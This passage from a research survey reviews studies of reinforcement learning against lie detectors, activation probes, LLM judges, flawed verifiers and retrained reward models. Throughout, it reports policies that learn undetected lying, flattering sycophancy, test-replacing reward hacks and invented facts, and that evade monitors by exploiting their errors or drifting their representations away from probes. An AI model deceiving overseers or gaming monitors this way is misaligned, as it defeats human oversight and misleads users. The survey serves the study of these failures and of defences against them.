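The penalty favours honesty only to the extent that the reference model is honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence of this across fourteen sets of experiments. In every set, a stronger preference in the reward model for undetected lies over honest answers predicted a higher final rate of undetected deception, and so did a higher rate of such lies in the reference model. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly in twelve of the fourteen sets.

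### What a lower threshold could still catch

The deceptive GRPO policies evaded detection largely because of where the threshold was set. In the run with a 57% detection rate, almost all the policy's answers scored below the threshold used for labelling, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do. A developer could have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but would also have flagged more honest answers.

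This is because the labelling rule gave a lie just below the threshold the same reward as one far below it, so once a lie had passed, training gave little further reward for making it look more truthful.

This check is less useful for a policy that lies only occasionally. Since 85% of the DPO policy's answers were truthful, Cundy and Gleave expect that a lower threshold would mostly add false positives there. The check also works only while the lower threshold is not used in training. If a developer used it for labelling from the start, the run would simply have a higher detection rate, and the policy would train against the new threshold.

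### Larger models and other data

Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset, DolusChat. They expect that detection rate, exploration and the KL penalty will matter on other datasets, but that the point at which GRPO policies turn deceptive will vary. The follow-up also trained on DolusChat, using a close relative of GRPO, and extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion. With a 99% detection rate during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest.

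That trend is encouraging, but larger models also started out more honest. Before training, the smallest models deceived in around 80% of their answers and the largest in less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at moderate detection rates, larger reward models more accurately represented the raters' preference for undetected lies, but that the greater honesty of the larger reference models offset this effect.

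Detectors raised more false alarms when applied to data unlike their training data. At a detection rate of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers with Llama and 1.9% with Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other sets of true and false statements and applied them to DolusChat. The false positive rate rose to 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. Policies trained with these detectors were still about as honest as before, but so many false alarms would overwhelm the expensive raters.

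One version of the method drops the expensive raters and penalises every flagged answer, honest or not. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again at detection rates above 90%, where false positives became common. In the follow-up, deception did not rise again, even when the detector flagged about half of all honest answers.

A high detection rate on DolusChat may also fail to carry over to lies that a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle and several disclosed the damaging fact almost plainly. But Wen and colleagues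 found a similar problem with a probing method, which identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly but did little better than chance on their own policy's errors.

### Simulated raters and an imperfect judge

The raters in these experiments are formulas that always compare one truthful answer with one lie. They never compare two honest answers to decide which is more useful. Much of the reward in real preference data comes from comparisons of that kind, which might dilute the incentive to lie or hide it among other signals, and DolusChat can't be used to tell which.

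Half of the answers in the data are lies, which also makes the detector look more useful than it is. Cundy and Gleave calculate that, with an 80% detection rate, their method needs expert labels for about 54,600 of 120,000 answers. If experts checked the same number at random, they would catch about 45% of lies, more than the third needed for honesty to earn more reward on average, and a lie's wording would not affect its chance of being checked. The detector becomes worthwhile when lies are rare. In one of their examples, a tenth of the answers are lies and developers fit a cheaper detector to 300 answers. The method then needs 18,000 expert labels, while checking that many answers at random would catch only about 15% of lies.

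The deception labels were also imperfect. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to judge which of the policies' answers were deceptive, and its verdicts matched human labels 91% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the original instructions for this judge with stricter ones that also covered misleading omissions. The stricter instructions raised the measured deception rate from 23.5% to 30% on answers from an untrained model, and from 57.5% to 74% on answers from a policy trained with a 70% detection rate. The two versions disagreed on 33 of the trained policy's answers. A person who reviewed these without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter version on 28. The original judge missed more deceptive answers after training than before, so the published deception rates for trained policies are probably too low.

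### Drift from the reference model and changes inside the policy

Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of frontier models can rely on a strong KL penalty, given the trend toward weaker ones. In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training, rather than fixing it, to hold the policy's divergence from the reference model near 0.15. That is twice the 0.075 reported for the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3, an open language model, so the honest policies in these experiments had room to drift further than at least one real model did. They acknowledge that very aggressive training could go further still. They also tested no reasoning models, whose long chains of thought may make deception harder to detect.

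Finally, the detector always read the original model's activations, even when the text came from the trained policy, so a policy could lower its score only by changing what it wrote. As a check, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes to the activations of trained policies with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found the same rates of undetected deception, within the variation between runs. Because the detector only helped to label data, this result doesn't settle what happens when a probe reads the policy's own activations and its score goes directly into the reward.

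## Fixed monitors in reinforcement learning

In the preference experiments, the lie detector influenced the policy only through labels that researchers fixed before reinforcement learning began. A monitor can also run during reinforcement learning, scoring each new output and changing its reward. Wong and colleagues, whose coding task appeared earlier, studied this arrangement in 670 training runs.

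### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues used three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learned to reward hack without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so. They ran each condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. The KL penalty was weak, with $\beta$ at 0.001, a hundredth of the default in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

Besides the coding task, there is a medical one, in which the policy answers patients' questions. Each question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. The policy gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. It learned to endorse patients' mistakes, even though right answers scored twice as high.

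In the third task, the policy writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. It earns reward for the number of factual claims, the share that Wikipedia supports, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims has double weight, which creates the loophole. Without a monitor, the policy filled its paragraphs with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

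The researchers tried two kinds of monitor, an activation probe and a language model judge. For coding, they trained the probe on examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance from other datasets, then applied it to the current policy's activations. The judge was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the policy, and its instructions described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. On saved coding answers, the probe classified 76% correctly and the judge 86%. In the basic setup, a flag deducted 3 points, the same number that passing the tests added.

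Most coding runs under either penalty still ended in reward hacking, and the policies learned little programming. When the loophole was closed, policies trained with the judge penalty solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, while those trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than policies trained without the loophole.

### Old errors and shifted representations

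Policies penalised by the probe first exploited its existing errors, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. The policies' internal representations shifted away from the probe only later, which the researchers call representation evasion.

Running the probe on both models separates the two. If $s_\theta(y)$ is the probe's score for output $y$ on the trained policy's activations and $s_0(y)$ is its score on the original model's, then

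$$s_\theta(y) = s_0(y) + \big[s_\theta(y) - s_0(y)\big]$$

and the term in brackets is the *representation drift*. The text is the same in both scores, so a change of wording can't produce drift. In the coding task, the probe flagged outputs that scored above 0.48. A hack that scores 0.3 on both models passes because of an old error. One that scores 0.7 on the original model and 0.4 on the trained policy passes because of a drift of −0.3.

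Under the probe penalty, drift averaged −0.24. The drift came last, but someone who examined only the finished policy wouldn't see that order and might wrongly conclude that the drift caused the hacking.

The drift was also local. It was large in the layer the probe read, smaller in a nearby earlier layer, and absent in the earliest layer tested. Later layers moved slightly in the opposite direction. A second probe on a distant layer might therefore still work, if it worked well before training.

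Wong and colleagues never let the training algorithm differentiate through the probe, so the policy received nothing but a number. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why that matters. If the penalty is simply the probe's score, its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

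The first part makes high-scoring outputs rarer. The second part lowers an output's score by changing the activations without changing the output, and it is present only if the algorithm differentiates through the probe. In the runs that Fel and colleagues evaluated, the original probe stayed largely reliable when training omitted the second part and degraded substantially when training included it. A newly fitted linear probe could usually detect the concept again, so the information had mostly moved rather than vanished.

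Wong and colleagues used only the first part and still found drift. The two results are compatible, because every update changes the weights that produce the activations, so the activations change even without the second part. How much they change probably depends on the task and on the pressure from the penalty, but neither set of experiments establishes this.

A developer can prevent a model from drifting past the probe by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used this method to reduce padding, meaning reasoning that a model writes after its answer can already be recovered from the earlier steps. Flagged outputs earned no reward and had no influence on the policy update. On programming problems, the probe rated 8% of outputs as padded, compared with 27% under ordinary training. A separate language-model judge, which never saw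 the probe's scores, rated 73% of outputs as faithful, compared with 49% under ordinary training. The original probe still distinguished padded from unpadded outputs perfectly after training.

That result is encouraging for a fixed overseer, but the policy could easily comply by stopping its writing sooner, and it would keep its reward. A policy that can't solve a programming problem loses most of its reward if it stops hacking. A frozen copy also doesn't protect against errors the probe already had.

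The judge reads only text, so representation drift can't affect it. Its failures came from how answers were presented. It was less accurate on hacks with reassuring material around the code. Some of that material became more common during training, though each feature alone correlated only weakly with the judge's errors.

More capable judges held up better. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B were 85% and 86% accurate on saved answers, but policies trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen and hurt GLM.

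### Random errors and exploitable ones

Wong and colleagues built simulated monitors to test how much accuracy matters by itself. These monitors used the true label of each answer but flipped some labels at random, giving an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. Their mistakes therefore had no pattern for a policy to learn. At 70% and 90%, the simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing hacks and preserving performance.

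The rewards explain why the 90% monitor worked. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks and each one caught loses 3 points, the average hack earns $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$. When hacking typically began to rise sharply, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so an honest attempt earned an average of $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 = 1.55$. False alarms on 10% of attempts reduce that to about 1.25, which is still more than the average hack earns.

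The same sum for the other monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured on saved answers, gives a more complicated picture.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
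| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The 70% monitor leaves hacking with a much higher expected reward than not hacking, while the judge makes the two almost equal. If the judge's errors had been random, it should have restrained hacking much better than the 70% monitor did. It did no better, which is good evidence that the policy exploited a pattern in those errors. The evidence from the probe is less clear. It caught only half of the hacks, so hacking would have had the higher expected reward even if the probe's misses had been random. Accuracy doesn't show this difference between the judge and the probe, because a monitor set to raise few false alarms can miss many hacks and still classify most answers correctly.

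Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $a$ and rejects right ones at rate $b$, whatever the answers look like. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks by a factor of $1 - a - b$. Learning slows but keeps its direction as long as that factor is positive. In one study they cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 76% when they flipped none.

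This tolerance has limits, as Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of rewards were wrong. Gupta and Joshi also point out that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

A small exploitable error can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added artificial flaws to an exact verifier for arithmetic problems. One version also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6% under that verifier and 85.6% under the exact one. The policy had learned to write fake program runs with arbitrary results. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the policy could put that word before its ordinary working.

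Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier did more harm, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. It pushed the policy steadily in one direction.

### A probe fitted to the policy's own hacks

The coding probe was fitted to unrelated data, so Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe to hacks from the first three unmonitored runs. They then trained policies against this new probe, using the same three seeds and seven new ones. Reward hacking stayed suppressed in both groups. The average drift was 0.0 on the repeated seeds and −0.32 on the new seeds, where it was at least as large as under the original probe.

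The two groups therefore behaved alike but differed internally. Wong and colleagues take this to mean that a probe must fit a particular run very closely to prevent drift. Three repeated seeds are a small sample, and it isn't clear which property of a run the probe has to match. The method would also be hard to use, because a developer would first have to complete a run that goes wrong and then repeat it.

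Drift without misconduct still matters, but it isn't yet evasion, since there is nothing for the monitor to miss. In one further run, the researchers lowered the original probe's threshold until it flagged about 60% of outputs early in training. The policy never reward hacked, so all of these flags were false alarms. Drift gradually removed them, and by the end the probe correctly flagged almost nothing.

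The researchers then tested the probe on saved hacks and found that its detection rate had fallen from 89% before the run to 48% after it. If the policy had discovered the loophole later, the monitor would probably have missed about half of its hacks. The decline was not visible during training in either the policy's behaviour or the monitor's verdicts.

### How the verdict enters the reward

Wong and colleagues compared three ways to use a verdict in the coding task. A *progressive penalty* grows with the monitor's score, a *thresholded penalty* subtracts the same amount from every flagged output, and *screening* drops flagged outputs from the update. They also varied the size of the penalty, from half to twice the reward for a correct solution, and the threshold for a flag. To put these choices on one scale, they measured how large the monitor's penalties were relative to the rest of the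 reward, averaged over the first 20 steps:

$$D = \operatorname{avg}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right)$$

A larger $D$ was correlated with less reward hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift in the probe runs (−0.24). Stronger signals therefore suppress hacking more and provoke more evasion, but the evidence for the effect on hacking is considerably firmer. The weakest penalties provoked no evasion before the policy learned the hack, because it could hack without evading and was penalized only occasionally.

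At the other extreme, 40% of runs with a progressive penalty at double weight degenerated into wrong answers. Such a penalty lowers the reward for nearly every output, including honest attempts. If every answer in a group is wrong and the monitor penalizes most of them, an irrelevant answer with a low monitor score earns more reward than the others, and GRPO reinforces it. Degenerate runs against probes had an average drift of −0.62, far more than ordinary hacking runs.

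Screening eliminated drift in the probe runs because discarded outputs don't push the policy away from what the probe flags. But the policy still found hacks that the probe had always missed, and screening didn't help with a judge.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten seeds. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Correct solutions that replaced the tests stayed in the data and earned full reward, so the policy kept learning to replace the tests.

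A penalty based on true labels can succeed where screening failed. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed penalty whenever an output really was a hack, which suppressed hacking without reducing task performance. The effect carried over to other programming problems, where a larger penalty cut one model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Penalties can evidently teach a policy to hack less, at least on tasks like these, so the problems in Wong and colleagues' runs came largely from the monitors' errors.

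### Easier problems and the other two tasks

Even without a monitor, the difficulty of the problems affected how often and how soon models learned to reward hack. Wong and colleagues assembled three sets of coding problems on which the untrained model's solve rates were 20%, 38% and 49%. Every unmonitored run on the hardest set ended in reward hacking. On the easiest set, 60% did, and hacking took hold about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

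Hacking never got less reward than solving the problems honestly in these unmonitored runs, so average reward alone doesn't explain why four in ten runs avoided it. A more likely reason is that GRPO compares answers to the same problem. When most of them are already correct, a hack gets no more reward than most of the others, so GRPO hardly reinforces it. But on a hard problem, the hack may be the only answer with a high reward.

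The researchers then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening.

| Task and monitor | Effect of the basic monitor | Change in hacking rate with the improved monitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
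| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of policies trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. The probe's threshold was so low that, on saved answers, it flagged 48% of honest answers along with 75% of hacks. A penalty would have punished many honest answers, whereas screening only discards them, which may be why performance fell so little.

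The biography probe shows that tests on saved data can overestimate how well a probe will work during training. It caught 68% of invented biographies in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared as reward hacking took hold. Easier problems and screening made the biography result slightly worse, so the recommendations don't apply to every case.

These results come from one small policy and three loopholes that the researchers knew about and could label. They used labelled answers from the same tasks to set several of the thresholds, including those for the medical and biography probes. A developer who doesn't know what the policy will exploit can't set thresholds this way in advance.

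### Seven flawed verifiers and one exact one

Accuracy on saved answers was a poor guide in these experiments, but another measurement may be better. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests this on a task where a program can compute the true score of every explanation. In the task, a set of access rules allows or blocks requests from an AI agent based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The program can check all 124,416 possible requests and list exactly which features determine each decision.

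The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to explain these decisions. Its true score combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of necessary features it cited). The researchers trained it for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against seven degraded ones. In all the runs, the exact verifier scored every output. Before training, the policy scored 0.731 on rules it had not seen.

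The table gives each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it picks the worse of two explanations. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. The random-error row shows the middle of three error rates.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
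| Rewards recall and ignores precision | 19% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |
| Uses a version of the rules with one missing | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |

The policy hacked two of these verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. Neither verifier penalized padding, so a long list was the safest way to score well. By the end, the verifier that rewarded only recall gave the policy 0.974 on unseen rules, when its true score was 0.692. The policy had learned to exploit an error that was there from the start, much as the coding policies first did with the probe.

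The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Almost every explanation named the right decision and earned full reward, so GRPO usually had no differences in reward to compare. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, and the policy neither improved nor evaded the verifier.

Random errors did more harm here than Wong and colleagues' results suggest. The verifier reads ten features per explanation, so a 15% chance of misreading each one corrupts about 80% of the scores. At 5%, training still reached 0.821. Researchers who describe random errors as harmless should specify whether they mean errors in single features or in whole scores.

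The three verifiers at the bottom of the table did little or no damage. The one with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low, but it mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking. The language model overrated explanations at first, and the researchers expected the policy to exploit this, but the model's rankings were nearly right too. Its task was much narrower than that of Wong and colleagues' judge, since it only identified which features an explanation cited.

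Across these runs, the damage grew with selection error. For the same amount of selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Training can push the policy toward overrated outputs, whereas underrating an output mostly wastes a training signal. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software and a second model, the effects went in the same direction but differed in size. The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough had caused a loss of about 0.22 points in the original runs. In ten repeated runs, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, and in three of them it was too small to distinguish from noise.

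### Errors that the training record can't reveal

Developers rarely have an exact verifier to run alongside the flawed one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training without one. In their idealised model, the flawed verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer along with some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They ask when $q$, the share of hacks among accepted answers, grows.

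Let $u$ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and let $v$ be the direction that makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. The share of hacks grows exactly when

$$u \cdot v + q\,|v|^2 > 0.$$

The first term, which can be negative, measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, because hacks that already pass earn reward and so are reinforced. If the first term is −0.2 and $|v|^2$ is 1, hacks die out when they make up less than 20% of accepted answers and spread when they make up more. In real training the directions also change, so this threshold would move.

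Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect errors the verifier accepted from the training record alone, even if it contains every output, verdict and weight update. Suppose everything a verifier accepts is correct in one case, while some of what the same verifier accepts is wrong in another. The policy receives identical rewards in both cases, so the two records are statistically identical. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking losing correct answers.

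Additional labels distinguish correct answers from errors that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to correct the policy's updates. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's opposing effect on the updates.

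The number of true labels needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifiers with the exact one. Using the exact verifier every tenth step restored most of the progress when the flaw had only stalled learning, but they needed it every second step when the flaw had caused a collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept the behaviour that triggered the flaw and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

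## Overseers retrained alongside the policy

Retraining the overseer on the policy's newer outputs may remove flaws that a fixed overseer would keep, provided someone labels those outputs correctly. Developers already retrain reward models this way, mainly because reward models become less accurate as the policy's outputs change.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the staleness to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and it is less accurate on the different answers the policy moves toward during training. Reward scores keep rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. The paper also shows that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training may miss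 the best policy even with unlimited labelled answers from the original policy.

The proposed remedy, updating the overseer during training, is also old. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example in which researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued that feedback during training would let people notice and correct such loopholes.

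### Iterated training from human feedback

The usual procedure repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these comparisons, often together with comparisons from earlier rounds.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, which stays fixed until the next round.

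Within a round, the policy still faces a fixed overseer and can exploit its errors. The second step improves the next overseer by adding information that the old one didn't have.

Some methods save labour by skipping that step. Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons but give each one a weight. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

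where $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. Comparisons between answers that the current policy would be likely to write therefore count for more. This improved the final policy in summarisation and chat experiments. But weighting can't add an exploit that is absent from the old data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward model update, using comparisons designed to capture how the policy has changed. Some of its training data carries labels from the original reward model, and such labels can repeat that model's mistakes.

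### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the full procedure for four rounds using AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing this kind of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Its scores also served as ground truth, which the researchers call the gold score.

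Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even beyond that point. The gap between the gold score and the trained reward model's score narrowed with each round. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

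Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best; the sample did slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Reward models | Newest model only, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Combining models gained little at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
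| Starting policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a point between the two | The original policy was the most robust |

Pooling keeps old exploits in the reward model's training data, and it also makes that data up to four times as large. The fixed-size sample separates these effects, because it contains examples from every round but is no larger than the newest data. It did only slightly better than the newest data, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from the amount of data. Forgetting old exploits, which lets a policy cycle in the two-style game described earlier, does not seem to have been the main problem here.

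The experiment also left out rater error, which is a more serious problem. The same 7-billion-parameter model labelled every comparison and defined the right answer, so the simulated raters could never be wrong. Wen and colleagues found that real people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Iterated training can correct a reward model that mispredicts raters' preferences. But if the policy has found something that fools the raters themselves, they will prefer it when they label new comparisons, and the next reward model will learn to reward it.

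### What restarting does to old habits

A policy that restarts from the original model each round loses what it learned in the previous round, good and bad. The comparison data still contains examples of the bad behaviour, so the next reward model can penalise it before the policy relearns it. Wolf and colleagues also tested continuing from the latest policy, with the same kind of sampled data. That policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, while the restarted policy improved every round.

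A better overseer can't easily correct a flaw that a policy always repeats. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which means the policy's answers had become less varied over long training. If every answer to a prompt has the same flaw, the overseer can't teach the policy to drop it by comparing those answers. Starting from a point between the original and latest policies worked better on average, but didn't fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

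Restarting probably also limits general evasion, because a policy can't carry a skill at passing overseers from one round to the next if developers discard its weights after each round. It has to relearn any such skill within a single round, against a reward model that has benefited from all the earlier rounds. The policy also loses its legitimate progress, which Wolf and colleagues note limits how far it can improve. They did not test the restarted or the continued policy against a reward model from outside the experiment, so their results can't confirm that continued training builds up a general skill at evasion.

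### When retraining reinforces an error

Correct labels may not be enough if the policy's outputs determine what gets labelled. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop they call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs reinforces the error.

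Accurate labels can make a reward model worse when the model is too simple to represent people's real preferences. Such a model has to be wrong somewhere, and its training data determines where. If the data comes from a narrow group of outputs, the model may fit those reasonably well and still push the policy in the wrong direction. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found collapse particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true preferences. In one simulation, the policy moved toward the best output and then drifted away. Increasing the reward model's capacity could help substantially, even without a special remedy.

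Their remedy makes the policy take the next retraining into account. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed. A policy that looked ahead would expect the reward model to lower its score for an overrated output once raters had seen it. In the simplest version, this adds a correction to the reward proportional to

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\|^2$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $U$ the true value, and the last factor measures how strongly one training example can change the score. Overrated outputs lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

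Developers don't normally know $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from the reward model's last two versions. They tested the exact and estimated corrections on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using another language model in place of the raters. On 817 questions, a separate judge preferred the policy with the exact correction in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But that policy had an advantage because its correction used the simulated raters' true preferences to choose among answers. The policy with the estimated correction won only 55%, with ties on almost half of the questions.

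Looking ahead also helps only if the labels are accurate. If raters overrate a persuasive falsehood that the reward model still scores low, $U$ in the formula represents the raters' mistaken opinion, and the correction would reward the policy for producing the falsehood.

### Searching for the reward model's failures

Iterated training reveals a flaw only after the policy has used it. Leike and colleagues suggested training separate agents to look for flaws in advance, so that people could review the flaws and add them to the feedback. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a method called Adv-RM, which replaces the human reviewer with a second reward model.

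Their attacking policy writes answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second model scores very low. If $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the second model, the attacker earns

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ usually above 1, as long as $R_1$ rates the answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. Otherwise it earns a much lower reward. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

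Disagreement between the models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers, so strong disagreement did identify bad answers there. Attacks on three leading reward models often succeeded, and human annotators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs. The flaws were crude, with one model giving high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt and another to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

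In experiments with real preference data, another policy trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, training against the repaired model only slightly raised the best quality the policy reached. Adv-RM therefore mostly postponed reward hacking and made it milder. It used three times as much compute as standard training, and adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

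Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to others. It is hard to tell whether this is evidence against general evasion, because the attacker received more reward when a second reward model gave its answers low scores. Training therefore selected against attacks that worked on both models. For the same reason, Adv-RM can miss errors that the two models share. The attacker and the final policy started from the same original model but were trained as separate copies, so whatever the attacker learned about exploiting reward models stayed out of the final policy.

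### Critics that learn with the policy

In the methods so far, the overseer changes between rounds. A critic can also change continuously, with the aim of giving the policy more useful feedback. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, train a mathematical reasoner alongside a smaller critic, which they call a discriminator. They cut the reasoner's chain of thought into slices, ending each one where a new step in the reasoning clearly begins or when it reaches 320 tokens. The critic marks each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoner's reward is

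$$R = R^m + R^s$$

where $R^m$ is 1 for a correct final answer and $R^s$ is the share of slices marked sound.

The critic is rewarded for distinguishing the reasoner's slices from reference slices, and for verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct. The second reward ties the critic to ground truth, but only loosely, since a chain with a correct answer can contain a bad step.

The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 54.0% to 61.3%. Comparing versions of the critic shows how much of the gain came from retraining it.

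| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With a fixed critic tuned for this task | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With a retrained critic, agreement reward only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| With a retrained critic, reference reward only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| With a retrained critic, both rewards | 61.3% | 44.3% |

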